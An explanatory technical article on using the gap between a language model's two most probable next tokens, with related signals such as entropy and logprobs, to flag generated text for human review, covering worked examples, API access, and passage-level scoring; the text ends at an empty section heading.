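# Using the gap between a language model's top two token probabilities to flag output for human review

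## Next-token probabilities and the gap between the top two

A large language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Before adding a token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Often one token gets nearly all of the probability. Sometimes the top two are almost equal, and a slightly different calculation could have led to different text. A monitoring program can look for these near-ties and flag the token, passage or answer for a person to check. "Confidence-drop monitoring" is a loose name for techniques that detect drops in token-level confidence during one generation.

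A near-tie means that the top two candidates for the next token have almost the same probability, which doesn't measure how likely the finished statement is to be false. Two candidates can tie because either would make a true sentence, and a model can also put almost all of its probability on a wrong word. Researchers have to test on each task whether near-ties accompany errors often enough to be worth a reviewer's time.

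### How a model picks a token

At each step the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, its final hidden state. Every token in the vocabulary has a list of numbers of its own, of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives that token's raw score, or logit. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. If token $i$ has logit $z_i$, its probability is

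$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentiation makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to one. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), which works through the same conversion, notes that discrete choice theory uses this formula under the name of multinomial logit. (Many systems also divide the logits by a "temperature" before this step, which sharpens or flattens the result. The example below sets it to 1, which changes nothing.)

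In an invented example, the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only four tokens, three of them city names. The logits are 5.00 for Canberra, 4.31 for Sydney, 2.26 for Melbourne and 1.97 for the other token. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 74.4, 9.6 and 7.2, which add up to 239.6. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.62 for Canberra, 0.31 for Sydney, 0.04 for Melbourne and 0.03 for the other token.

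The program that runs the model then chooses a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so it writes "Canberra". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would write "Sydney" in about 31 of every 100 runs. Some samplers first trim the list of candidates. *Top-b* (2026), for example, compares each candidate's probability with that of the most probable token. The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next position.

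A single choice between two almost equally likely tokens can therefore affect all the text after it. *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answers a question about how long the Roman Empire lasted. Changing one word in the reply, "over", led to a different continuation, that the empire "lasted for centuries".

### The top-two gap and the log gap

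Write $p_{(1)}$ for the probability of the most probable next token and $p_{(2)}$ for that of the runner-up. The top-two gap at that position is

$$g = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$$

In the Australian example, the gap $g$ is 0.62 − 0.31 = 0.31. The gap ranges from 0, when the top two tokens are tied, to 1, when the top token has all of the probability. A small gap also limits the top token's probability, $p_{(1)}$. The top two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so $p_{(1)}$ can be at most $(1+g)/2$. With a gap of 0.10, no token has a probability above 0.55.

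The log gap compares the same two candidates by their ratio:

$$\ell = \ln p_{(1)} - \ln p_{(2)} = z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}$$

In this example, the log gap is $\ln(0.62/0.31) = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. This equals the difference between the logits, 5.00 and 4.31, because both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels in the ratio. *MetaSteer* (2026) sets out this derivation and credits it to Raina and others. Since each logit is the product of the hidden state and a token's own list of numbers, the log gap depends only on the hidden state and the difference between the two tokens' lists.

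The two versions of the gap can give different results. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and the remaining probability is spread thinly over many other tokens, the log gap is ln 2, the same as for Canberra and Sydney, but the top-two gap is only 0.01. The log gap depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, while the top-two gap also shrinks when their sum is small. The two versions therefore need different thresholds.

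The log gap shows how large a disturbance it takes to change a greedy choice. Sydney overtakes Canberra only if its logit rises by a little more than 0.69 relative to Canberra's. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this and applies it to kernels, the low-level routines that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. One kernel matched the reference version on over 98% of all prompts, but it produced a different greedy token on more than a fifth of the prompts in one subset, because small margins make swaps easy.

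Some published "margins" differ from both of these quantities. *MARS* (2026), a method for speeding up generation, uses the ratio of the second-highest logit to the highest. In the example, that ratio is 4.31/5.00, or 0.86. Adding 10 to all four logits raises it to 0.95, although every probability stays the same. *MARS* warns that one logit ratio can correspond to very different probability ratios, depending on how large the logits are. It reports that a substantial fraction of steps show only a weak preference between the top two tokens, with a ratio between 0.9 and 1.0, but that range cannot be converted into a range of top-two gaps.

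The names also vary. *Probability Margin*, a documentation page for CVS Health's uncertainty-scoring software, defines a score as the top-two gap averaged over a response. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) calls the same average the vocabulary gap. *Do Uncertainty Signals Help?* (2026) defines "margin of confidence" as one minus the gap, so a higher value means more uncertainty, despite the name.

### Related signals from the same probabilities

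Many experiments test a close relative of the gap, and their results do not automatically carry over. The top probability is simply $p_{(1)}$. A logprob is the logarithm of one token's probability, and it is the form in which programming interfaces usually return these numbers. It is zero for a certain token and increasingly negative for less likely ones. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the candidates:

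$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

It is zero when one token has everything and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

| Signal | Formula | Value for "The capital of Australia is" |
|---|---|---|
| Top-two gap | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.31 |
| Log gap | $\ln p_{(1)} - \ln p_{(2)}$ | 0.69 |
| Top probability | $p_{(1)}$ | 0.62 |
| Logprob of "Canberra" | $\ln p_{(1)}$ | −0.48 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$ | 0.89 (the maximum for four tokens is 1.39) |

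Two more invented distributions show that the gap and entropy can rank uncertainty in opposite orders. In the first, two tokens have probability 0.5 each. In the second, one token has 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each. The top probability is 0.5 in both. The first is more uncertain by the gap, which is 0 compared with 0.49 for the second. The second is more uncertain by entropy, which is 2.65 nats compared with 0.69 for the first. Both rankings are valid because the gap measures how close the top two tokens are, while entropy measures how widely probability is spread across all tokens.

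All of these measures except the chosen token's logprob describe the model's probabilities before a token is chosen. *ARES* (2025) treats entropy as a property of the decision process, not of the resulting token, and the same applies to the gap. If sampling picks the runner-up, "Sydney", the gap at that position is still 0.31, so a monitor for sampled text would also need to log the chosen token's probability. CVS Health's definition treats the selected token and the top token as the same, which is guaranteed only under greedy decoding.

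A small gap may also be a poor measure of how hard a question is. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) distinguish confidence, which belongs to one model and its response, from difficulty, which they define as the share of a group of models that get the problem wrong. They took 500 problems from each of two mathematics collections and, for each model under study, estimated difficulty from the other models in a pool of eight. Average token entropy had a rank correlation with difficulty of only 0.26 on one collection and 0.24 on the other, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly and 0 that they had no consistent relation. A signal based on how often a model's answer changed when they reworded the problem reached 0.56 and 0.53. The entropy results are only indirect evidence about the gap, which is a related measure.

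### Where the idea came from

The top-two gap is older than large language models. It comes from active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that a person should label, so that it can learn more from fewer labels. The simplest strategy is to choose the examples the current model is least certain about. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes three ways to find them: pick the example with the lowest top probability, the one with the highest entropy, or the one with the smallest difference between the two most probable labels. Settles credits the third method, called margin sampling, to Scheffer and others (2001), who were training a system to label words in web documents and wanted it to ask the user about the difficult ones. This is close to flagging tokens for human review, except that the user's answers went back into training.

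The argument for the margin was that it takes the second most likely label into account, while the top probability ignores all the alternatives. With only two possible labels, all three strategies select the same examples. Settles gives one such case, in which a classifier had to tell posts about baseball from posts about hockey. Its accuracy was 81% after training on 30 labelled posts chosen by uncertainty, compared with 73% after training on 30 chosen at random. With more than two possible labels, the strategies differ, and the comparisons Settles cites had mixed results. He thought the margin was better suited to reducing classification errors, but warned that it ignores most of the distribution when the label set is very large.

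That warning matters here because a language model's label set is very large. Huang and colleagues point out that generating a token amounts to classification with the entire vocabulary as the set of classes, so the old definition applies without any change to the formula. However, the assumption of a single right label no longer holds, because several next words can be equally good.

The practice of marking doubtful words for a human reader has a separate history, first in speech recognition and then in machine translation. *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Ueffing and Ney, 2007) describes an extensive literature on confidence in speech recognition, with uses that include dialogue systems. It dates the first study of confidence in statistical translation to 2003, when Gandrabur and Foster estimated whether a short run of suggested words correctly continued a translator's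 sentence. A workshop team at Johns Hopkins University took up the problem that summer and published its results in *Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation* (Blatz, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2004).

*Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation* (Ueffing and Ney, 2003) introduced word posterior probabilities. To score a word, the method takes a list of candidate translations of the whole sentence, adds up the probabilities of those that contain the word, and divides by the total for all candidates. A word that appears in most of the likely translations scores high. The 2007 article compares each word's score with a threshold tuned on separate data and labels the words below it as incorrect. It proposes, among other uses, marking those words for post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine output. The score differs from a top-two gap because it combines probabilities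 across complete sentences, but a monitor for a language model would follow the same workflow.

### Terms for judging a signal

To test a signal, researchers collect outputs that people or automatic tests have already judged correct or incorrect, then measure how well the signal separates the two groups. The most common measure is AUROC, the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it doesn't require a threshold.

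Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the outputs are right. Of all answers given a confidence of 0.8, for example, about 80% should be correct. A signal can rank well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every score would leave AUROC unchanged but make the stated probabilities badly wrong. A raw top-two gap is not an estimate of the probability that an output is right, so the 0.31 in the Australian example does not mean a 31% chance that "Canberra" is correct.

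Three numbers describe how a monitor performs at a given threshold. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the monitor flags 200, of which 60 are wrong. The review rate is the share of answers that go to a person, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Recall is the share of wrong answers that the monitor flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. The monitor does better than flagging 200 answers at random, which would catch about 20 errors, but 40 wrong answers still go out unreviewed. Moving the threshold to catch more of them will usually send more correct answers to the reviewer too.

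To turn token probabilities into a useful flag, the software has to measure the gap between the top two at each token and combine the gaps into a score for a passage or an answer. It may also look for sudden drops in the gap while the model is generating. Its operators then have to test whether the signal correlates with errors on their task, set a threshold that doesn't flag more output than their reviewers can check, and show the flag to a person who can act on it.

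## Measuring the gap in a running model, and why it can be small

A monitoring program needs the probabilities of the two most likely candidates for each token to compute the top-two gap. An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can always record these probabilities. One that uses a provider's model through an API gets them only if the provider returns them, and OpenAI doesn't return them for some of its strongest models.

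### Which interfaces return token probabilities

OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its Chat Completions interface, describes a `logprobs` setting that returns the logprob of each token in the model's message. To see the token's competitors, the developer also has to set `top_logprobs`, which adds a list of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. In the Australian example, the list would start with −0.48 for Canberra and −1.17 for Sydney. The monitor exponentiates these to get 0.62 and 0.31, then subtracts to find the top-two gap, 0.31. Subtracting the logprobs themselves gives the log gap, 0.69.

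The interface sometimes returns fewer candidates than the developer asked for. If it returns only the top one, with probability $p$, the runner-up has probability at most $1-p$, so the gap is at least $2p-1$. With $p = 0.98$, the gap is at least 0.96, which rules out a near-tie. If the program that runs the model picks a token outside the 20 most likely, the interface returns −9999.0 instead of the token's real logprob. A monitor that averages logprobs over an answer has to remove this placeholder first.

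These logprobs cover only part of what a model generates. The response lists them for the tokens of the message and, separately, for the tokens of a refusal. It doesn't list them for the arguments that a model passes to outside tools, or for the hidden reasoning that a reasoning model generates before it answers, though OpenAI does report the number of reasoning tokens.

This omission matters because an error can start in the hidden part. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* that a model can confidently build later steps on an earlier mistake. If the near-tie came in the hidden part and the answer only repeats the result, every visible token could have a large gap.

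OpenAI doesn't return logprobs for many of its newer models, even for the visible answer. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither logprobs nor a custom temperature. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers switching models, states that they must remove the logprob settings unless they set "reasoning effort", which controls how much hidden working the model does, to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that option. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so an operator who wants to measure the gap on those two models has to turn off reasoning.

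Even the documented rule needs checking with a real request. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that rules out logprobs for reasoning models in general. The changelog entry for GPT-6.2, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, doesn't mention logprobs. Moving back to GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 is only a short-term fix, since OpenAI plans to shut both down on 14 January 2027.

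Google's Gemini models have a similar feature, which returns scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced it for Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. Google Cloud documents one setting that turns logprobs on and another for the number of candidates. LangChain, a software library for building applications on language models, gives the permitted number as 1 to 20. The feature may not be available through all of Google's interfaces. A developer's forum post, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that the newer Interactions interface has no such settings.

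An operator who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, doesn't depend on any of this. The program has every logit at every step, including the steps of the hidden reasoning, and can read them before it applies a temperature. Storage needn't be a problem either. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer involves 100 million logits, but the log gap needs only the two largest at each position, or 2,000 numbers. (The top-two gap needs one more number per position, the softmax denominator.)

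OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available since October 2026, takes a question and a set of possible answers from the developer and returns probabilities for the answers instead of for tokens. In an example from TuttoTech's *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a customer complains of being charged twice, and the model gives a probability of 0.95 that the message belongs with the billing department. The developer's software can forward the message automatically if the probability is above a threshold and send it to a person otherwise. Because the developer has fixed the options, the probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer. But the API classifies finished text, so it can't locate the points where another model's top two tokens had nearly equal probabilities while it was generating that text.

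### What a list of 20 candidates leaves out

A list of 20 candidates is enough for the top-two gap, which uses only the first two. Entropy uses the whole vocabulary, so a shortened list makes it too low.

In the earlier invented distribution, one token has a probability of 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, so the entropy is 2.65 nats. A list of the top 20 tokens holds the leading token and nineteen of the others, and these 20 contribute only 1.22 nats. The gap is 0.49 with or without the 31 missing tokens.

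The monitor can at least put limits on what is missing. Let $r$ be the probability outside the list, $N$ the number of tokens outside it, and $p_{(20)}$ the probability of the last token on it. No token outside can be more probable than that last one, so

$$r \ln \frac{1}{p_{(20)}} \;\le\; \text{missing entropy} \;\le\; r \ln \frac{N}{r}$$

The upper limit applies when the leftover probability is spread evenly over all the remaining tokens. With $r$ at 0.31 in the example and about 100,000 tokens outside the list, the list alone shows only that the true entropy is between 2.65 and 5.15 nats. If the top 20 hold 99.9% of the probability, the missing part is at most about 0.02 nats and hardly matters. The estimate is therefore least accurate when the model spreads its probability most widely, which is when someone using entropy would most want an accurate figure.

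### Temperature, sampling and restricted formats

Temperature changes the gap without any change in the network's output. The program divides every logit by $T$ before applying softmax, so the log gap becomes

$$\ell_T = \frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{T}$$

In the Australian example, $T = 0.5$ doubles the log gap from 0.69 to 1.38. Canberra's probability rises to about 0.80, Sydney's falls to 0.20, and the top-two gap grows from 0.31 to about 0.60. At $T = 2$, the log gap halves and the top-two gap shrinks to about 0.13. A monitor that flags gaps below 0.2 would flag this token at $T = 2$ but not at $T = 1$ or $T = 0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the adjusted gap approaches 1 unless the top two tokens are exactly tied, so the monitor flags almost nothing.

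The simplest solution is to compute the gap from the original logits, whatever temperature the program uses for sampling. An operator who uses an outside provider first has to find out whether the returned log probabilities already include the temperature. OpenAI's Chat Completions reference doesn't specify this. An operator can test it, on a model that allows both settings, by sending the same prompt at $T = 1$ and $T = 0.5$. If the log gap at the first token doubles, the returned values include the temperature, and multiplying the log gap by $T$ gives the log gap at $T = 1$.

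Other sampling settings can have similar effects. With `top_p`, also known as nucleus sampling, the program keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a given share of the probability. At 0.9, only Canberra and Sydney remain. Rescaling their probabilities to add up to one gives two thirds and one third, for a gap of 0.33, while the log gap is still 0.69. At 0.5, only Canberra remains, so a monitor that reads the rescaled probabilities has no second candidate to compare.

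Sampling may also choose a token other than the top candidate, as the LangChain documentation warns for Gemini. A monitor should therefore take the two largest values from the candidate list, whether or not the chosen token is one of them. The top-two gap is the same whichever token the program draws. To show how unlikely the chosen token was, a monitor can use a signed gap, which is that token's probability minus that of its best competitor. For "Melbourne", the signed gap is 0.04 − 0.62 = −0.58.

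Developers often require output in a fixed format, such as one that other software can read. They commonly enforce it by ruling out every token that would break the format and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Where the format allows only one token, such as a closing bracket, the rescaled gap is always 1 and carries no information about the content. A restriction can also make a small gap look large. If the list of permitted answers leaves out Sydney, Canberra's share rises to 0.62/0.69 = 0.90, Melbourne's rises to 0.06, and the gap goes from 0.31 to 0.84. Someone who sees only the restricted probabilities would think Canberra was the clear favourite, although the unrestricted model gave Sydney half as much probability as Canberra.

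A restriction can also force the model to choose among tokens it had given little probability. If only Melbourne and the fourth token are allowed, their probabilities rise from 0.04 and 0.03 to 0.57 and 0.43. The gap is then 0.14, even though the two tokens originally had a combined probability of only 7%. An operator with access to the original logits can detect this by also recording how much probability the restriction removed, which is 93% here.

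OpenAI's `logit_bias` setting lets a developer add a number to a token's logit. If that token is one of the top two, a gap measured after the change partly reflects the added number.

### The gap, the top probability and entropy

Operators will often have to rely on experiments that tested top probability or entropy, so it helps to know how far these can differ from the gap. For top probability there is an exact answer. By definition, $p_{(1)} = g + p_{(2)}$. The runner-up's probability can't be negative, so $p_{(1)}$ is at least $g$. Combined with the upper limit from the first section, this gives

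$$g \;\le\; p_{(1)} \;\le\; \frac{1+g}{2}$$

The width of this range is $(1-g)/2$, so it narrows as the gap grows. A gap of 0.90 means the top probability is between 0.90 and 0.95, so the gap and the top probability are nearly interchangeable as signals. A gap of 0.10 allows a top probability anywhere between 0.10 and 0.55. The two signals differ most at near-ties, which a gap monitor is meant to find.

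The inequality also implies that a monitor that flags every token with a top probability below 0.55 will catch every token with a gap below 0.10. It will also flag some tokens with no close competitor, such as one with a probability of 0.50 when every other candidate has 0.01.

A large gap guarantees low entropy, but entropy can be low or high when the gap is small. With a gap of 0.99 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, entropy can't exceed about 0.17 nats. If the top two tokens are exactly tied, entropy can range from about 0.69 nats, when each has a probability of 0.5, to about 11.5 nats, when all 100,000 tokens are equally likely.

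| Invented distribution | Top-two gap | Log gap | Top probability | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close race: 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Wide spread: 0.30, then fourteen tokens at 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.79 | 0.30 | 2.46 |

The top-two gap and entropy rank these two distributions in opposite orders, as they did with the earlier pair. Here top probability gives the same ranking as entropy, and the log gap gives the same ranking as the top-two gap.

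Which ranking is more useful depends on the reviewer's job. When the probability is split mainly between two tokens, the model might be choosing between 1914 and 1915 as the year of an event, and a reviewer can look up which is right. When it is spread across many tokens, the question could have fifteen acceptable answers, or the model could have no good candidate. A reviewer would need to see more of the candidate tokens to tell these apart.

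Changing the temperature can also reverse which of two tokens has the larger top-two gap. At $T = 1$, the wide spread has a smaller gap than the Australian example, 0.25 compared with 0.31. At $T = 0.5$, its gap is larger, about 0.70 compared with 0.60. Temperature doesn't change the order of log gaps, because it divides them all by the same number.

### Near-ties that aren't errors

Synonyms are one harmless cause of a near-tie. If "large" and "big" fit a sentence equally well, the model may split its probability between them, and the gap will be small even though the sentence means the same either way. This gap reflects uncertainty about wording, so flagging it wastes the reviewer's time if the monitor is meant to catch false statements.

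Questions with several right answers produce the same pattern. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-2, an early open-weight model from Meta, to name an American president. Barack Obama and Abraham Lincoln would both have been correct, and the most likely first token of the name had a probability of only 0.377. By the inequality above, the top-two gap was no larger than that. When asked about the future of the universe, the model gave a very high probability to one hypothesis, although physicists haven't settled the matter. A monitor based on either the top probability or the gap would flag the answer about the president for review before the answer about the universe.

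Names also show the effect of splitting words into tokens. Ma and colleagues note that "Barack" starts with the token "Bar". The choice among presidents happens at that token, and few sensible continuations remain after it. The gap can therefore be small at the first token of a name and close to 1 at the next, although a reader sees a single word. Several names may also share a first token, so the top two tokens don't always correspond to the two most likely answers.

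In longer texts, perhaps the most common reason for a small gap is that the model can phrase the same thing in several ways. Wen and colleagues give an example from a logic puzzle about football players who swap positions. When the model was about to state its conclusion, the three most likely first words were "At" (0.252), "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173), so the gap was 0.03. "At the end of the match", "After the three swaps" and "Now" all led to the same conclusion.

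The real mistake came earlier in the same response. Claire had just traded places with the right midfielder, but the model wrote that she was now left midfielder. It gave "left" a probability of 0.773 and the correct word, "right", 0.222.

| Position in the puzzle response | Chosen token | Runner-up | Top-two gap | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the conclusion (harmless) | "At", 0.252 | "After", 0.222 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
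| Claire's new position (wrong) | "left", 0.773 | "right", 0.222 | 0.55 | 1.25 |

A monitor with a threshold of 0.1 would flag "At" and miss the error, "left". To catch "left", it would need a threshold above 0.55. Since the gap never exceeds the top probability, it would then flag every token in the response whose top probability was 0.55 or less, including nearly every free choice of phrasing. This example shows that the smallest gap in a response doesn't always mark its weakest point, but not how often this happens. Experiments that compare kinds of tokens give a better idea of that.

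### Using the size of the logits

Ma and colleagues argue that softmax discards the information a monitor would need to tell these cases apart. Suppose one model's training data contains a question three times, with a different answer each time, and another's contains it 3,000 times, with the same three answers equally often. Both models may give each answer a probability of one third, although the second had far more evidence that all three are acceptable. Ma and colleagues expect the difference to appear in the size of the logits. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. Both pairs have a top-two gap of 0.76 and a log gap of 2, so neither measure can distinguish them.

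Their method, LogTokU, works with the $K$ largest logits. It treats each one as an amount of evidence, $\alpha_k$, for that token, with a total of $\alpha_0$. From these it computes two scores:

$$\text{AU} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\big(\psi(\alpha_k+1) - \psi(\alpha_0+1)\big), \qquad \text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

AU is aleatoric uncertainty, which here means how evenly the evidence is divided among the candidates. Its formula is the average entropy under a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. EU is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, and it falls as the total evidence grows. High and low values of the two scores give four cases, which Ma and colleagues illustrate with tokens from LLaMA-2's answer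 to a medical question. The gap column in the table below is a rough guide, because AU depends on all $K$ candidates rather than just the top two.

| Logits | AU | EU | Usual top-two gap | Example from the medical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One high, the rest low | Low | Low | Large | The stock phrase "has been" |
| Several high | High | Low | Small | A comma, where other words would also fit |
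| All low, one above the rest | Low | High | Large | "Glucomannan", a product already named earlier in the answer |
| All low and similar | High | High | Small | "Chromium", recommended for people with diabetes |

If the scores work as intended, they would correct both false alarms and misses by a gap monitor. The comma wouldn't need a flag despite its small gap, because the evidence for several tokens is strong. The repeated product name might need one even though its gap is large.

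Adding the same amount to every logit changes EU, as it does the logit ratio in *MARS*, but leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is a serious objection to reading the size of the logits this way. With $K = 4$, adding 10 to all four logits in the Australian example lowers EU from 0.23 to 0.07.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that training restrains the logits in practice. They rewrite the standard training loss, cross-entropy, as the loss of a method that uses logits as evidence plus a term that limits their size. This doesn't settle the question, because the total loss still doesn't change when every logit shifts by the same amount. Its derivative with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, and these differences sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the loss doesn't directly push the overall level of the logits up or down. Other features of training,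 such as parameter sharing across contexts or penalties on large parameters, could still make that level informative. An operator would have to test whether they do for each model.

Most users of commercial interfaces also can't compute LogTokU. A logprob equals the logit minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, and this subtraction removes the overall level that EU depends on. The candidate lists from OpenAI or Google are enough to compute the top-two gap and the log gap, but the logits can't be recovered from them.

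### Separating wording from fact

Another approach keeps the probabilities but groups the candidates by meaning. Fadeeva and others proposed it in 2024 as claim-conditioned probability, for checking factual statements in generated text. At each word, the method replaces the chosen word with each of the model's likely alternatives and passes the resulting versions to a separate program, a natural language inference model. This program classifies each alternative as having the same meaning as the original, contradicting it, or doing neither. The score is the probability of the alternatives with the same meaning, including the chosen word, divided by the probability of those that either agree or contradict:

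$$\text{CCP} = \frac{P(\text{same meaning})}{P(\text{same meaning}) + P(\text{contradiction})}$$

Suppose a model has written "The new stadium is" and its candidates for the next token are "large" (0.40), "big" (0.38), "small" (0.12) and "in" (0.10). The top-two gap is only 0.02, even though "large" and "big" make nearly the same claim. "Small" contradicts them, and "in" would start a statement about the stadium's location. The method divides the combined probability of "large" and "big" by the total for "large", "big" and "small", which gives a score of 0.78/0.90, or about 0.87. It leaves out "in" because uncertainty about which fact to mention next isn't uncertainty about whether the stated fact is true.

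In the football puzzle, none of the likely alternatives to "At" contradicts it, so its score should be close to 1. The error, "left", scores 0.773/(0.773 + 0.222), or 0.78, because its only serious alternative contradicts it. This order is more useful because the error now has the lower score, but 0.78 is still too high to be much of a warning. Removing uncertainty about wording can prevent false alarms, but it can't make a model less confident in a wrong fact.

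The method takes more computation than subtracting two numbers, because the inference model has to classify several alternatives for every word. That model's mistakes also affect the result, and single words are sometimes hard to classify before the sentence is complete. The list of 20 candidates from a commercial interface would usually include enough alternatives.

Wen and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability alongside other existing methods. They took 300 responses that contained a wrong step, in mathematics and in logic, from each of three models (Llama, Qwen and Mistral), and measured how often each method located the first wrong step. When each method marked the most uncertain 10% of a response, claim-conditioned probability found the step in 20% to 31% of responses, depending on the model and task. Scoring steps by their least likely token found it in 15% to 27%, and scoring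 them by their highest entropy found it in 13% to 25%. With 20% marked, the ranges were 34% to 54%, 28% to 50% and 24% to 50%, respectively.

Claim-conditioned probability matched or beat both simpler signals for every model and task, which suggests that grouping by meaning helps a little. But most of the individual differences are small for samples of 300, where a result around 50% has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. The experiment also used the method outside its original purpose. Fadeeva and others designed it to detect false claims in factual text, and Wen and colleagues caution that such errors may arise differently from mistakes in reasoning. The comparison didn't include the top-two gap, so we don't know how much the method improves on a gap monitor.

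## Turning token gaps into a score for a passage or an answer

A monitor that logs the top-two gap records one number per token, which can mean several hundred for a page of text. A reviewer decides whether to check a whole answer, so the monitor needs a rule that turns these numbers into a single score. Two monitors that log the same gaps can flag different answers if one uses the average gap and the other uses the smallest.

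### The mean and the minimum

Write $g_t$ for the gap at token $t$ and $L$ for the number of tokens. The two simplest scores are

$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} g_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad g_{\min} = \min_t g_t$$

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, nine with a gap of 0.98 and one near-tie with a gap of 0.05. The mean gap is 0.887 and the minimum is 0.05. If the answer instead has a hundred tokens, and the other ninety-nine have gaps of 0.98, the near-tie only lowers the mean from 0.98 to 0.971, while the minimum is still 0.05. A reviewer who sees only the mean could therefore miss the near-tie, even if that token is a drug dose that should be checked.

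The minimum has the opposite fault, because it tends to fall as text gets longer. An extra token can lower it but can't raise it. Suppose 1% of tokens are harmless near-ties and they occur independently. The chance that an answer contains at least one is $1 - 0.99^L$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, which is about 10% for 10 tokens, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. A monitor that flags any answer with a near-tie would then flag almost every long answer. Near-ties in real text probably cluster, which would change these figures, but longer answers would still tend to have lower minimums.

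The minimum also doesn't show how many near-ties there are, since a passage with one near-tie can get the same score as a passage with twenty. The smallest gap often comes from a harmless choice of wording, as it did in the football puzzle.

A compromise is to average the $m$ smallest gaps. With the gaps sorted from smallest to largest as $g_{[1]}, g_{[2]}, \dots$, the score is

$$\bar{g}_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} g_{[i]}$$

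| Rule | 10 tokens, one near-tie | 100 tokens, one near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all gaps | 0.887 | 0.971 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean of the three smallest | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mean of the smallest 10% | 0.05 | 0.887 |

With $m$ fixed at three, a single near-tie affects the score less than it affects the minimum, but longer answers are still more likely to contain three small gaps. Setting $m$ to a fraction of the answer's length reduces this length effect but brings back dilution, as the last row shows. None of these rules uses token order, unlike the sliding windows that some monitors use to detect sudden drops.

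### How length affects averages

Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect for several scores related to the gap, on translation, news summaries and GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The study fitted a straight line between each score and output length, using 2,000 examples from each dataset. The probability of the whole output, which is the product of its token probabilities, made longer outputs look less certain, whereas two per-token averages, mean entropy and perplexity (which is based on the average logprob), made them look more certain.

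Translation quality hardly changed with length, so the trend in the translation scores was misleading. On GSM8K, longer solutions were correct less often, although their per-token averages indicated more confidence. One likely reason is that models become more confident as they generate an answer. *Token Signature* (2025) plots the probabilities of the first 50 tokens in greedy answers and finds that they rise from earlier to later tokens on GSM8K and on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems. A longer answer then contains more of these high-probability tokens, which raises its average.

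Vashurin and colleagues correct for length by using the fitted line to predict the score of an output of that length, then subtracting the prediction from the actual score. For a mean gap, this would be

$$\bar{g}_{\text{corrected}} = \bar{g} - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from earlier outputs on the same task. Suppose the line predicts a mean gap of 0.90 for 50 tokens and 0.94 for 400. A mean gap of 0.92 is then 0.02 above normal for the short answer and 0.02 below normal for the long one. This version needs no labelled answers. Where length really does go with quality, as on GSM8K, the method also fits a line between quality and length and adds that trend back, which requires outputs that someone has already graded. Vashurin and colleagues report better rankings with the correction, but they didn't test it on the top-two gap.

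### Mean and minimum on the same answers

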